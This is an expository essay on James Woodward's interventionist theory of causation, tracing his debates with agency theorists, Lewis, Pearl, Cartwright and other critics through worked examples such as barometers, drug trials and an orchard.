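# James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation

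## Causes as means of changing their effects

James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, set out in full in *Making Things Happen* (Woodward 2003), holds that causes are means of changing their effects. X causes Y if a suitable change to X, which Woodward calls an intervention, would change Y. The theory is one of the manipulability theories, which explain causation by what would change if someone or something manipulated the cause. Before Woodward, most philosophers had little sympathy for such theories, although many statisticians and designers of experiments had long thought along these lines.

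A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm but does not cause it. Low air pressure causes both the storm and the low reading. All three occur together, so anyone who says that low pressure causes storms but low readings do not must mean more by "causes" than "occurs together with."

Woodward holds that a causal claim adds to a correlation by describing what would happen under a change. Pushing a barometer's needle up to "fair" with a finger would not stop a storm, but changing the air pressure, if anyone could, would change the weather. A correlation is enough for forecasting, but control requires a cause. In *Causation and Manipulability*, his survey of the field for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward quotes a 1979 textbook on experimental design by Cook and Campbell: "Causation implies that by varying one factor I can make another vary." This is a counterfactual claim,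 meaning a claim about what would happen if something were different, so it can be true even if nobody varies the factor.

Part of the case for treating causes as means of changing their effects is that it explains why people care about causes at all. Intellectual curiosity alone would not easily explain why people value causal knowledge above knowledge of mere correlations, and it is even harder to explain that way why animals and small children pick up on causal relationships. As van der Galiën (2018) reports the argument in *Making Things Happen*, a commentary named after Woodward's book, Woodward thinks the benefit must be practical, as when people learn that manure makes a field more productive or that eating gets rid of hunger. This doesn't make causation subjective. Ned Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, stresses that the dependence exists whether or not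 anyone cares about it. Our interest in changing things only explains why we have a concept for this kind of dependence and not for some other.

A review of Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* compares theories of causation using the claim that hitting a piano key causes a sound. For a regularity theorist, in the tradition of David Hume, the claim means that sounds regularly follow hit keys. For a process theorist, it means that energy passes from finger to hammer to string to air. For Woodward, it means that some intervention on the key would change the sound. For example, hitting the key harder would produce a louder note.

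### Variables, arrows and equations

Woodward treats causes and effects as variables, which can take more than one value. Some are magnitudes, such as air pressure, and others have just two values. In an example from the book that Hall quotes, the claim that aspirin relieves headaches relates a variable *A*, whether or not someone takes aspirin, to a variable *H*, whether or not the headache goes away. If causes are things one could change, they must be variables, because a change requires at least two states.

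A diagram shows the causal relationships among variables as arrows. For the weather, let *P* be the air pressure, *B* the barometer reading and *S* the storm. One arrow runs from *P* to *B* and another from *P* to *S*, with none between *B* and *S*. Equations add the detail of how each variable depends on the others. Let *P* = 1 stand for low pressure, *B* = 1 for a low reading and *S* = 1 for a storm, and pretend that the connections never fail:

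*B* = *P*
*S* = *P*

In ordinary algebra one could now write *S* = *B*, equating the storm variable with the barometer reading. That step is not valid for structural equations, because the variable on the left depends on those on the right but not the reverse. *S* = *B* would fit every day's weather on record, but it would still be false because it implies that moving the barometer's needle would affect the storm.

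Hall gives a recipe, accurate to a close approximation, for working out what an intervention would do. One changes the chosen variable, leaves every variable that doesn't depend on it at its actual value, and recalculates the ones that do. On a day of low pressure, setting the reading to 0 leaves *P* at 1, because pressure doesn't depend on the reading. *S* also stays at 1, because the storm depends only on *P*. If the pressure is set to 0 instead, both the reading and the storm go to 0.

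The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causal models is closely related to Woodward's, has a notation for this difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose that pressure is low on three days in ten. The probability of a storm given that one *observes* a low reading, Pr(*S* = 1 | *B* = 1), is then 1. The probability of a storm given that an intervention *sets* the reading low, Pr(*S* = 1 | do(*B* = 1)), is 0.3, the overall probability of a storm.

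Correlations can leave the causal facts open even when one has all of them. Woodward shows this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with two small systems of equations, which are easier to follow with numbers put in. In the first, *U* and *V* stand for everything unmeasured:

*Y* = 2*X* + *U*
*Z* = *X* + 3*Y* + *V*

Now substitute the first equation into the second, and write *W* for the leftover 3*U* + *V*:

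*Y* = 2*X* + *U*
*Z* = 7*X* + *W*

The two systems have the same solutions, so they fit the same correlations among *X*, *Y* and *Z*. But suppose someone intervenes to raise *Y* by one unit without changing *X* or the unmeasured factors. *Z* rises by 3 if the first system is right, but stays the same if the second is right, because there *Y* and *Z* are correlated only through *X* and the unmeasured factors they share. On Woodward's view, the two systems differ causally only in what they imply about the result of this hypothetical experiment.

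Woodward begins with type causation, which is causation between kinds of event, as in "Aspirin relieves headaches." Token causation holds between single events, as in "The aspirin John took relieved his headache." For type causation, Woodward requires the effect's response to an intervention to be at least roughly repeatable. According to van der Galiën, this excludes cases like the one lottery ticket that happened to win the jackpot.

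Causation between single events comes second in the theory and requires an additional step. Suppose gunman one shoots and kills a man. Gunman two doesn't shoot, but would have shot and killed the man if gunman one hadn't. Gunman one's shot caused the death, even though the man would have died without it. The theory handles this case by combining two interventions. One holds gunman two to what he actually did, which was not to shoot, and the other changes whether gunman one shoots. The death then depends on gunman one's shot. Woodward grants in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such accounts handle many of the standard puzzle cases about single events, but not all.

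### The agency theory

Before Woodward, R. G. Collingwood (1940) and Douglas Gasking (1955) tied causation to manipulation by humans. In 1971, Georg Henrik von Wright gave a more developed version of this view, on which "p is the cause of q" means "that I could bring about q, if I could do (so that) p".

Explaining causation in terms of action may seem circular, because "doing" and "bringing about" are already causal words. Von Wright answers by distinguishing an action's result from its consequences. When I open a window, the result is that the window is open. The action doesn't cause this result, because the result is logically part of the action. If the window stays shut, I haven't opened it. Causation comes in only with the consequences of the window's being open, such as the airing of the room. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, a study of manipulation theories, points out that von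 Wright did not think causes need agents in order to exist. The open window airs the room however it came to be open. For von Wright, it is our *concept* of a cause that depends on our concept of action.

Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave the agency theory its best-known modern form in a 1993 paper, "Causation as a Secondary Quality". They held that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. They spelled this out using what they called the agent probability of B given A, which is the probability that B would hold if one freely chose to make A happen. If it is higher than the plain probability of B, A is a cause of B. If the two are equal, any correlation between A and B is spurious.

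Menzies and Price hoped in this way to define causation reductively, that is, without using any causal notions. They took colour as their model. Red things can be defined as things that look red to normal observers, and this definition isn't circular, because a child can learn what "looks red" means from samples, without already having the concept of red. Menzies and Price thought "bringing about" works the same way. Everyone has from an early age the experience of "doing one thing and thence achieving another", and can learn the notion from such cases with no prior idea of cause and effect.

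How reductive the 1993 paper was meant to be is disputed. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) replies to Woodward that the paper aimed to analyse the *concept* of causation, not to reduce causation itself to something non-causal. Price would now drop even the conceptual reduction and ask instead how agents come to think in causal terms. But he accepts that the 1993 paper had an opportunity to disclaim reductive analysis and did not take it.

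Causes that nobody can manipulate were a difficulty for the agency theory from the start. Menzies and Price gave the example of the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Friction between continental plates caused it, and no agent can move those plates. They argued that seismologists can manipulate artificial simulations of moving plates, and that the causal claim extends to the real plates because these resemble the simulations in their intrinsic, non-causal features. Woodward objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that small models often fail to scale up, because processes missing from the model matter a great deal at full size. A model is a good guide only if the same causal processes are at work in it as in the earth's crust. If so, the resemblance is causal after all, and the theory has failed to reduce causation to non-causal terms.

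Von Wright had faced the same problem with the eruption of Vesuvius that destroyed Pompeii. He proposed breaking the eruption down into familiar events that people can manipulate, such as a stone falling on a man's head and killing him. This is plausible enough for volcanoes but much less so for galaxies that attract one another, the case Woodward raises against it in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

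### The barometer and the free experimenter

The agency theory has trouble covering causes that people cannot manipulate. The barometer case is more damaging to the theory, since anybody can move the needle.

The theory at first gives the right result for the barometer. As before, pressure is low on three days in ten, and storms occur on exactly those days. An experimenter tosses a coin each morning and sets the dial to "low" if it lands heads. Over many mornings, storms follow on three in ten of the days when the experimenter sets the dial to "low", the same proportion as on all days. The agent probability of a storm therefore equals its plain probability, so the correlation between reading and storm counts as spurious.

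Suppose the experimenter checks the air pressure first and freely chooses to set the dial to "low" on all and only the low-pressure days. A storm follows every time she picks "low". The probability of a storm given her free act is therefore 1, compared with 0.3 overall, so the dial causes storms according to the definition.

Woodward points out that a person's act of setting a barometer dial can be free both in the sense of being uncoerced and in the stronger sense of having no deterministic cause. Her choices could still be correlated with the atmospheric pressure in either case. If she sets the dial by tossing a coin instead of watching the pressure, the settings have nothing to do with the weather. The relevant difference is how the settings are produced, not whether her act is free.

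Menzies and Price might reply that agent probabilities should be assessed from the agent's own point of view. An experimenter who has already read the pressure knows whether a storm is coming, so she learns nothing new from her choice of dial setting. This reply seems right, but it concedes that her knowledge of the common cause, the pressure, screens off the dial setting from the storm, and that the freedom of her choice plays no part.

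One could also require that the free act not correlate with any other cause of the thing it manipulates. The pressure-watcher's act fails this condition because it correlates with the air pressure, which normally moves the dial. Woodward finds hints of this condition in Price's earlier work. But it has little to do with freedom in the ordinary sense, and it is not enough, because the act might influence the effect by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. For example, a doctor who hands out a useless pill can make patients better through the placebo effect, no matter how independently she chose who would get it. Woodward's four-condition definition of an intervention is an attempt to specify the right kind of manipulation without mentioning freedom or people.

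### Two classic objections

Strandin thinks the most important objection to the older theories is that they fail to give a sufficient condition for causation. Philosophers have mostly raised two other objections, both against manipulability theories in general.

One problem with defining causation in terms of manipulation is circularity. To manipulate something is to cause it to change, so the definition appears to presuppose causation.

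Critics also charge agency theories with anthropomorphism, meaning that they model causation too closely on human action. The moon's gravity causes the tides, though no one can change the moon's gravity. Causes were also at work in the very early universe, when it was too hot for atoms to form and no agents existed. A theory that ties causation to what people can do seems either to deny these facts or to make them depend on us.

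Answering one of the two objections makes the other harder for agency theorists to answer. To avoid circularity, they must treat human action as something we understand independently of causation, which gives it a special status. But the more special they make it, the harder it is to see why causal claims should apply where there are no humans. To avoid this problem, Woodward first gives up the reductive definition.

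### Woodward and Lewis

That decision also separates him from David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory, first put forward in *Causation* (Lewis 1973), was the standard one when Woodward wrote. Like Woodward, Lewis explains causation by what would have happened if things had been different, so both must settle what to change and what to hold constant when imagining the difference. Both also refuse to reason backwards from effects to causes, as in "if the barometer had read high, the pressure would have been high".

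Lewis, whose theory is about single events, uses possible worlds to determine what would have happened without some event. Roughly, he considers the worlds most similar to ours in which the event doesn't occur. The most important criterion for similarity is avoiding big, widespread violations of the laws of nature, followed by matching particular facts exactly over as large a region as possible. Avoiding small, local violations matters less. The most similar world is usually just like ours until shortly before the event, when a "small miracle" prevents it. Officially, none of these criteria mentions causes, so Lewis can offer a reductive definition of causation, which Woodward cannot do because he defines interventions in causal terms.

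An intervention works much like one of Lewis's small miracles, since each separates the event from its usual causes. Woodward suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this similarity is why Lewis's rather ad hoc ranking works as well as it does, since the ranking happens to pick out roughly the relationships one could use for control. But the two accounts sometimes give different results. Suppose *Y* equals 3 if and only if *X* equals 1.5, and that *X* is in fact 1.5. On Lewis's account, it is true that if *X* were between 1 and 3, *Y* would be 3, because *X* already lies between 1 and 3 in the actual world, and no world is more like the actual world than itself. Woodward counts the same claim as false, since an intervention could set *X* to 2, and then *Y* would not be 3. His answer seems better for anyone who wants to know how to make *Y* equal 3.

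Woodward's aims have also moved further from Lewis's over time. In *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism*, Woodward (2014) defends the theory as a contribution to methodology rather than a set of theses about the metaphysics of causation.

Hall agrees with most of Woodward's criticism of Lewis but thinks Woodward gave up on reduction too quickly. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at noon and a window breaks. Hall would take the complete physical state of the world at noon, change only the small region containing her throw so that she stands idle instead, and apply the laws of physics to work out what happens next. In that case, the window doesn't break. This gives the right counterfactual without miracles or any notion of intervention. Hall admits that the method sets aside chancy laws and relativity, and relies on a prior idea of what counts as Suzy's "default" state.

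## What counts as an intervention

Woodward models interventions on well-run experiments. Woodward (2000) describes an intervention as an idealized experimental manipulation, a process from outside that changes X in such a way that any change in Y results entirely from the change in X. *Making Things Happen* turns this into four conditions on an intervention variable I, the variable that does the changing. In the wording that Baumgartner quotes in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, they come to this. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if:

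1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch for X. When I takes certain values, X stops depending on its other causes and depends on I alone.
3. Every causal route from I to Y passes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

An intervention itself is an event, in which I takes some value and thereby causes X to take a particular value.

### A drug trial

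Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug cures an illness. X is whether a patient takes the drug, and Y is whether the patient recovers. The researchers toss a coin (I) for each patient in the trial. Outside the trial, whether people take the drug depends on their doctors, their money and their fears. In the trial, patients take the drug if the coin lands heads and don't if it lands tails, whatever they or their doctors would have preferred. The coin affects recovery only through the drug, and it is unrelated to patients' age or health. If there are enough patients to make luck unimportant, and more of them recover after heads than after tails, the drug must be the reason.

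The following cases each break one of the conditions. In the first, the drug raises the chance of recovery from 40 to 70 percent, but the patients ignore the coin, and half of each group take the drug. Because the coin doesn't cause anyone to take the drug, 55 percent of both groups recover, and the researchers wrongly conclude that the drug does nothing.

Next, suppose that everyone in the heads group takes the drug, while half of the tails group buy it at a pharmacy. The coin now influences who takes the drug, but it doesn't work as a switch, because money still affects who takes it. Recovery is 70 percent in the heads group and 55 percent in the tails group, so the drug appears half as effective as it is. Comparing takers with non-takers, regardless of how their coins fell, can be even more misleading. Suppose that the drug is useless and that each group has 50 rich patients, of whom 80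 percent recover anyway, and 50 poor ones, of whom 40 percent do. If the rich patients in the tails group buy the drug, 100 of the 150 takers recover, but only 20 of the 50 non-takers do, so the drug seems to raise recovery from 40 to 67 percent.

The placebo effect violates the condition on routes because the coin toss also affects recovery through the patients' expectations. The researchers then credit a useless drug with the benefit of being treated. The usual remedy is to give the tails group a dummy pill. The condition allows intermediate steps between the coin toss and taking the drug, such as a nurse handing it over, and between taking the drug and recovery, such as a fall in blood pressure.

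Finally, suppose doctors choose who gets the drug and favour healthier patients. More of the treated patients recover, so a useless drug again looks effective. The patient's health is a common cause of the doctor's choice and the recovery, just as air pressure is a common cause of the barometer reading and the storm. This problem differs from the placebo effect because the doctor's choice doesn't itself make the patient healthier. If doctors favoured the sickest patients instead, a good drug could look useless.

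The switch condition is stricter than some good experiments require. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward describes Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines's work on "soft" interventions, which add a new influence on X without removing the old ones. For example, researchers might give people random amounts of extra income. Each person's total income still depends on their job, but the extra part doesn't correlate with the job or with anything else, so the researchers can still learn about income's effects. For learning about causes, a source of variation unrelated to X's other causes seems to matter more than completely removing their influence on X.

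### Pearl's notion of an intervention

Pearl's notion of an intervention is simpler. Each equation in his models stands for a separate mechanism, and to intervene on X is to replace the equation for X with one that sets its value, leaving the other equations unchanged. In the weather example, *B* = 0 replaces *B* = *P*, while *S* = *P* stays. On the diagram, this erases every arrow into *B*. Pearl needs no variable I and doesn't have to specify an effect, whereas Woodward, who worked out his definition partly with Christopher Hitchcock, always defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular Y.

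Pearl's requirement that an intervention on X leave every other mechanism intact seems too broad, because it includes the mechanism, if there is one, by which X affects Y. Researchers who wanted to find out whether a drug cures an illness would first have to know whether their trial had disturbed the link between the drug and the cure. But people do learn about causes from experiments, so it should be possible to describe an experiment without assuming its result. Woodward's four conditions concern the causes of X and the other routes to Y, and don't specify whether X causes Y.

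Woodward also wants to isolate what *X* contributes. Pearl defines the causal effect of *X* on *Y* as the distribution that *Y* would have if *X* were set to a given value. In the equation *Y* = 2*X* + *U*, with *U* equal to 10, setting *X* to 3 makes *Y* equal 16, but 10 of that comes from *U*. Woodward prefers to compare two interventions on *X* against the same background, which here is the value of *U*. Setting *X* to 3 instead of 0 raises *Y* by 6, which is the contribution of *X* alone. If the equation isn't linear, the difference can depend on the background, so one has to state that too.

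In practice, the same manipulation can be an intervention with respect to one Y but not another. A pill might relieve pain through the placebo effect but have no such effect on a broken bone. Handing out the pill could then be an intervention on pill-taking with respect to the healing of the bone, but not with respect to the pain. Pearl's operation avoids this problem because, by stipulation, it changes only X. Experimenters can't stipulate this, but they can check whether a manipulation meets Woodward's conditions.

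### Interventions without people

Woodward answers the charge of anthropomorphism by making no reference to human beings in the four conditions. A chance mutation that disables a gene in some plants can be an intervention on the gene with respect to flower colour. It shuts the gene off regardless of what the gene's usual regulators are doing, and it may well have no other influence on colour and no connection with the soil. Scientists call such cases natural experiments. A doctor's free choice of patients, however, can fail to be an intervention. Causal claims about the early universe are true if a process of the right kind would have changed the effect, even though nobody could have been there to start it.

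Woodward thinks human action matters to how people learn about causes. In a passage Price quotes, he suggests that people treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default, and that they are right often enough for the habit to be useful. Someone in an unfamiliar house flips a wall switch a few times, sees a light go on and off, and concludes that the switch controls the light. A baby with a string running from its leg to a mobile can learn the same way.

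Price argues that this leaves Woodward much closer to the agency theory than Woodward allows. Price concedes that free actions aren't always interventions, but he compares this to judging the colour of a tie in a shop. Shoppers learn to correct for odd lighting, and nobody concludes that colour has nothing to do with how things look. Similarly, Price thinks we get the idea of an intervention by starting from action and correcting for its known errors. He also denies that the agency theory implies there were no causes before there were agents. Sunsets were red before anything had eyes, because we apply our own concept of red to them, and Price says the same about causes. Woodward needs some grounds for extending causal claims to places no one can reach, such as the inside of the sun, and Price sees no reason why an agency theorist couldn't use the same grounds.

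These replies mostly answer the charge that the agency theory makes causes depend on people, but they don't make agency any more useful for distinguishing causes from correlations. Someone correcting for the errors of free action needs a standard, and the available one is Woodward's four conditions, in which agency plays no part.

Philosophers still disagree about whether causation depends on a point of view. Price compares "cause" with "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but people on each side of a border correctly apply the word to those on the other side. He imagines agents for whom time runs the opposite way. They would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects, and he thinks neither side would be wrong. He also uses an example from Woodward's book, in which a patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but nobody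 counts the stranger's absence as a cause, because nobody considers the visit a serious possibility. Woodward admits that such judgments depend partly on our interests.

Woodward's definition can't settle the question of time-reversed agents, because it takes the direction of causation for granted when it requires that the intervention I cause X. It therefore doesn't answer Price's question of where that direction comes from. But Woodward can leave that question open and still explain why the coin toss is a better guide to the drug's effects than the doctors' choices.

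### Moving the moon

The moon's gravity causes the tides, so on Woodward's theory some intervention on the moon's pull would change the tides. It is hard to think of one, because anything massive enough to shift the moon, such as a passing planet, would also pull on the oceans directly. Woodward accepts that there may be no physically possible way to change the moon's pull without also affecting the tides in some other way.

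Woodward replies that the intervention need only be "logically or conceptually possible", and that what matters is whether we have a well-grounded theory for working out what would follow. For the tides, we have Newton's theory, in which the moon's tide-raising force falls with the cube of its distance, so doubling that distance while changing nothing else would cut the force to an eighth. Physicists often reason this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward gives the example of a blow delivered at a single instant, which probably never occurs in nature but has a well-behaved mathematical description.

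Some changes fail even this lenient test. Suppose a variable has the values lizard, kitten and raven. Nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a lizard, so the intervention is not well defined, and "being a raven causes blackness" does not qualify as a causal claim. Woodward suggests replacing it with a claim about the genes and chemical pathways behind the bird's pigment, which biologists know how to manipulate. If intervening only meant setting a variable in an equation, as it does for Pearl, being a raven would count as a cause.

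Merely setting values also does not show which variable causes the other. Woodward credits Hitchcock with observing that one can write the equation relating the moon's pull to the tides either way round, and calculate how the pull would differ if the tides did. But the tides do not cause the moon's pull, as considering the possible interventions shows. Changing the pull would change the tides, whereas holding back the tide with a barrier would not change the pull.

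Marcellesi objects in *Interventionism* that logical possibility is far too weak a requirement. According to Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y if there is a possible intervention on X that will change Y, with the other variables held fixed. Birth control pills don't cause epilepsy, but there is no contradiction in supposing that someone intervenes on pill-taking and epilepsy follows every time. Such an intervention is therefore logically possible, so the pills would count as a cause. By the same reasoning, almost anything would cause almost anything else.

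The natural reply is that Woodward meant that Y *would* change if one could intervene on X repeatedly, as he explains elsewhere in the book in a passage that Baumgartner quotes. On this reading, the intervention can be however far-fetched, but its results must be those it would have in a world that works like ours, where the pill doesn't cause epilepsy. Marcellesi thinks the reworded definition has the same defect. Whether it does depends on what one keeps fixed when imagining the intervention, and Woodward seems to keep the right things fixed by appealing to established theory. Marcellesi's further objection is harder to dismiss. He grants that choosing the relevant worlds by Lewis's criteria might work, but those criteria rely on laws of nature, which Woodward had hoped to do without. And anyone willing to rely on laws could adopt an account like Hall's, which doesn't need interventions.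 Woodward can weaken this objection by relying on generalizations that fall short of laws, such as those of pharmacology, but he still needs something to play the role of laws.

In *Getting Rid of Interventions*, Alexander Reutlinger (2012) turns a similar worry into a dilemma. If interventions need only be logically possible, we can explain what causal claims mean without them, and Woodward's theory becomes an ordinary counterfactual theory. If we keep them anyway, we will evaluate counterfactuals incorrectly. Reutlinger proposes instead that we imagine a small miracle, in Lewis's sense, changing X and work out what happens to Y.

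Glynn (2013), in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, tries to show that miracles can replace interventions. He starts from cases that Woodward's theory handles better than Lewis's. Suppose a power cut stops a hundred clocks and also puts out the lights. The claim that the lights would have stayed on if the clocks hadn't stopped is false. Yet it is true on Lewis's theory, because a world where one small miracle prevents the power cut ranks as closer to ours than a world where a hundred miracles keep the clocks going. Woodward avoids this result because preventing the power cut would affect the lights by a route that doesn't go through the clocks, and so isn't an intervention on the clocks. Glynn avoids it too, by stipulating a separate miracle for each clock at the moment when it would have stopped.

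Miracles this abrupt cause their own problems, as one of Woodward's examples shows. A driver is late for an appointment because being in the left lane of a freeway kept them from reaching an exit on the right. But if a miracle moved the car instantly into the right lane, other drivers might swerve or crash into it, and the driver might be late anyway. By definition, an intervention can't have side effects like these on the lateness. To solve this problem, Glynn holds fixed some of what actually happened between the two events, such as the fact that nobody crashed or swerved. On his definition, which uses no explicitly causal terms, one event counts as a cause of another if there is some set of actual events and absences between them such that, with these held fixed and the first event miraculously removed, the second doesn't happen.

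Woodward replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, that one can't tell where to insert the miracles, or describe the causal routes, without causal information. This looks incomplete as an answer to Glynn, who requires only that a suitable set of events exist, so nobody has to know the causal routes to choose it. But Glynn's definition is limited to single events, and Woodward begins with causation between kinds of event.

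Woodward's better reply, directed at Reutlinger, is that miracles and interventions sometimes lead to different conclusions about what causes what. One can stipulate that a variable changes from raven to lizard, so an account that merely sets values will find a cause where Woodward finds none. It will also do so for two entangled particles, whose spins are linked by a conservation law. Setting one spin and calculating the other suggests that the first causes the second, but most physicists deny this because nobody can use one spin to control the other. Requiring that interventions be possible therefore helps rule out false causal claims, at least for those who share Woodward's judgments about these cases.

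Woodward's standard of possibility may not be strong enough for all his purposes. Pearl holds that in a model of the whole universe "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene, and Woodward has some sympathy with this view. Reutlinger, in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians?*, answers that one can always imagine an extra particle arriving from outside. No such particle exists, and it may be physically impossible, but the same was true of the change to the moon. In a universe that obeyed Newton's laws, one could even calculate what the particle would do. A standard that allows interventions on the moon therefore appears to allow interventions on the whole universe too. Woodward leaves the case unresolved.

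## Direct and total causes, modularity and invariance

A cause can act on its effect by two routes that cancel each other out. Intervening on the cause then leaves the effect unchanged, even though the cause influences it along each route. Woodward handles such cases by using interventions to define several kinds of cause.

An imaginary orchard can serve as an illustration. *X* is the amount of pesticide a farmer sprays, *W* the number of healthy trees, *Z* the number of bee colonies and *Y* the harvest in crates, all measured as differences from a normal year:

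*W* = 3*X*
*Z* = −*X*
*Y* = 2*W* + 6*Z*

Each unit of pesticide saves three trees, which adds six crates to the harvest. It also kills one bee colony, and the lost pollination reduces the harvest by six crates. The harvest therefore stays the same however much the farmer sprays.

In *Invariance, Modularity, and All That*, Woodward (2008) calls *X* a total cause of *Y* if and only if an intervention on *X* alone would change *Y* for some values of the other variables. The pesticide is therefore not a total cause of the harvest. The word "alone" rules out a counterexample from the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, in which *X* has no influence on *Y* but every intervention on *X* happens to coincide with a separate intervention that changes *Y*. Without the restriction, *X* would count as a cause of *Y*.

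Woodward defines direct and contributing causes on page 59 of *Making Things Happen*. Both definitions are relative to a variable set, the variables that a causal description includes. *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables in the set stay fixed at some value. *X* is a contributing cause of *Y* if and only if a chain of direct causes leads from *X* to *Y*, and some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while every variable off that chain stays fixed.

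If the farmer replaces the dead bee colonies, so that *Z* stays fixed, each unit of pesticide adds six crates to the harvest. If she instead keeps *W* fixed, by felling a healthy tree for each one the spray saves, each unit reduces the harvest by six crates. The pesticide is therefore a contributing cause of the harvest by both routes. A farmer who can only choose how much to spray needs to know the total effect, but one who can also buy bees needs to know the effect by each route.

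If the variable set includes both trees and bees, the pesticide is not a direct cause of the harvest, because spraying makes no difference when both are held fixed. If the trees are dropped from the set, substituting 3*X* for *W* gives *Y* = 6*X* + 6*Z*. Spraying with the bees held fixed then adds six crates, so the pesticide is now a direct cause, even though nothing in the orchard has changed. A direct cause is one with no intermediate step in the variable set, even if there are intermediate steps in the world.

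If the farmer also leaves the bees out of the variable set, only the pesticide and the harvest remain, and the pesticide no longer counts even as a contributing cause. This looks wrong, because the spray is still saving trees and killing bees. Michael Strevens objects to this dependence on a variable set, and Woodward later removed it from the definition of a contributing cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) argues against that change.

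If a chain of direct causes runs from *X* to *Y*, *X* need not be a contributing cause of *Y*. In a well-known example, someone throws potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flames purple, and the fire then ignites a nearby object. The salts affect the fire and the fire affects the object, but the object would also have caught fire if the flames had stayed orange. The definition of a contributing cause therefore also requires that some intervention on *X* change *Y*.

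Biologists combine interventions in the way these definitions suggest. In Woodward's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a backup gene complex switches on and produces the same trait when the main one stops working, so disabling only the main complex makes no visible difference. A geneticist who suspects this can keep the backup inactive and then vary the main complex. If the trait then changes, the main complex contributes to it.

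### Modularity

Holding the bees fixed while spraying the trees makes sense only if one can break the link between pesticide and bees without disturbing the rest of the orchard. Woodward calls this property modularity. A system of equations is modular if and only if each equation continues to hold under some range of interventions on the variables on its right-hand side, and one can intervene on the variable on its left-hand side in a way that disrupts only that equation. The idea is that each equation should represent a distinct mechanism, and that distinct mechanisms can change independently.

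Woodward uses modularity to choose between systems of equations that, like the pair compared earlier, fit the same correlations but disagree about interventions. Take this system, with *U* and *V* again standing for everything unmeasured:

*Y* = 2*X* + *U*
*Z* = 3*X* + 4*Y* + *V*

Substituting for *Y* in the equation for *Z*, and writing *T* for 4*U* + *V*, gives another:

*Y* = 2*X* + *U*
*Z* = 11*X* + *T*

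Suppose that *X* is 1 and the unmeasured factors are 0, so that *Y* is 2 and *Z* is 11. An intervention then sets *Y* to 10. *Z* rises to 43 if the true causal equation is *Z* = 3*X* + 4*Y* + *V*, but stays at 11 if it is *Z* = 11*X* + *T*.

Suppose that *Z* in fact rises to 43. The equation *Z* = 11*X* + *T* then fails, even though the intervention replaced only the equation for *Y*. It fails because the coefficient 11 is the sum 3 + (4 × 2). The 3 is the direct influence of *X* on *Z*, and the 4 × 2 is its influence through *Y*, which depends on the coefficient 2 in the equation for *Y*. Once an intervention cuts *Y* off from *X*, an extra unit of *X* adds only 3 to *Z*. A system that contains *Z* = 11*X* + *T* is therefore not modular if *Z* = 3*X* + 4*Y* + *V* is true, because disrupting its equation for *Y* also disrupts its equation for *Z*.

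The equation *Z* = 11*X* + *T* still gives the total effect of *X* correctly, because raising *X* by one unit and letting the variables that depend on it change raises *Z* by 11. But the equation combines two mechanisms, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them.

Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman argue that a system of equations that isn't modular must leave something out. Suppose that every possible way of moving a barometer's needle also altered the connection between air pressure and storms. Moving the needle would then affect storms even if the pressure stayed the same, and a diagram with no arrow from barometer to storm would omit this effect.

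### Cartwright's toaster

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues that many causal systems are not modular. The version of modularity she attacks requires each effect to have a cause that affects nothing else in the system. One of her counterexamples is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes the toast rack open and breaks an electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so the two move together, and nothing in a working toaster moves the rack without also breaking the circuit.

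Hausman answers that the toaster's lever is only part of what makes the rack move. The complete cause also includes helping factors, such as the bolts, which do not affect the circuit. Cartwright thinks this confuses the causal laws at work in the toaster with the reason those laws are at work. The bolts belong to the design, and she says it is meaningless to ask whether levers move racks unless we have a particular design in mind.

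Woodward replies that it doesn't matter whether the bolts count as a cause. Anyone can unbolt the rack, or saw it off, and then move it without moving the lever. Modularity requires no more than this, whether or not the result is still a toaster of the same design. The connection between lever and rack also makes sense outside a toaster, since two rigid parts bolted together will move together in any machine that leaves them room. Engineers can reuse a component in a new machine because its behaviour doesn't depend entirely on the old one.

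This answers the toaster example, but Cartwright's carburettor is a harder case because it has no bolt to undo. A carburettor mixes air and petrol for an engine. In *Causation: One Word; Many Things*, Cartwright says that the shape of its chamber helps determine how air pressure affects the airflow, how much petrol the air draws in and how much each source of petrol contributes to the mixture. Engineers save space and materials by using one shape for several jobs. Changing the shape to alter one of these laws also alters the others, and Cartwright concludes that modularity fails.

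However, Woodward's definition requires only *some* way to disrupt each equation by itself, and there may be ways other than changing the chamber's shape. A fan could in principle set the airflow regardless of the pressure, without changing the chamber. Cartwright also objects that universal modularity would make it impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse. This objection is serious if "possible" means possible in practice, but much less so on the lenient standard that Woodward applies to moving the moon.

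Perhaps two mechanisms could share all their parts. Woodward considers the neurons that are active both when an animal grasps a peanut and when it sees another animal do so. Damage to them would disrupt both abilities, but each ability also relies on neurons that the other doesn't use, so damage to those could still disrupt either ability by itself. If two abilities had every part in common, Woodward asks, why not say that a single mechanism performs two tasks? This is a fair question, but if mechanisms count as distinct only when someone could disrupt them separately, no example could ever show distinct mechanisms that are inseparable. Woodward challenges critics to supply another principled way of counting mechanisms.

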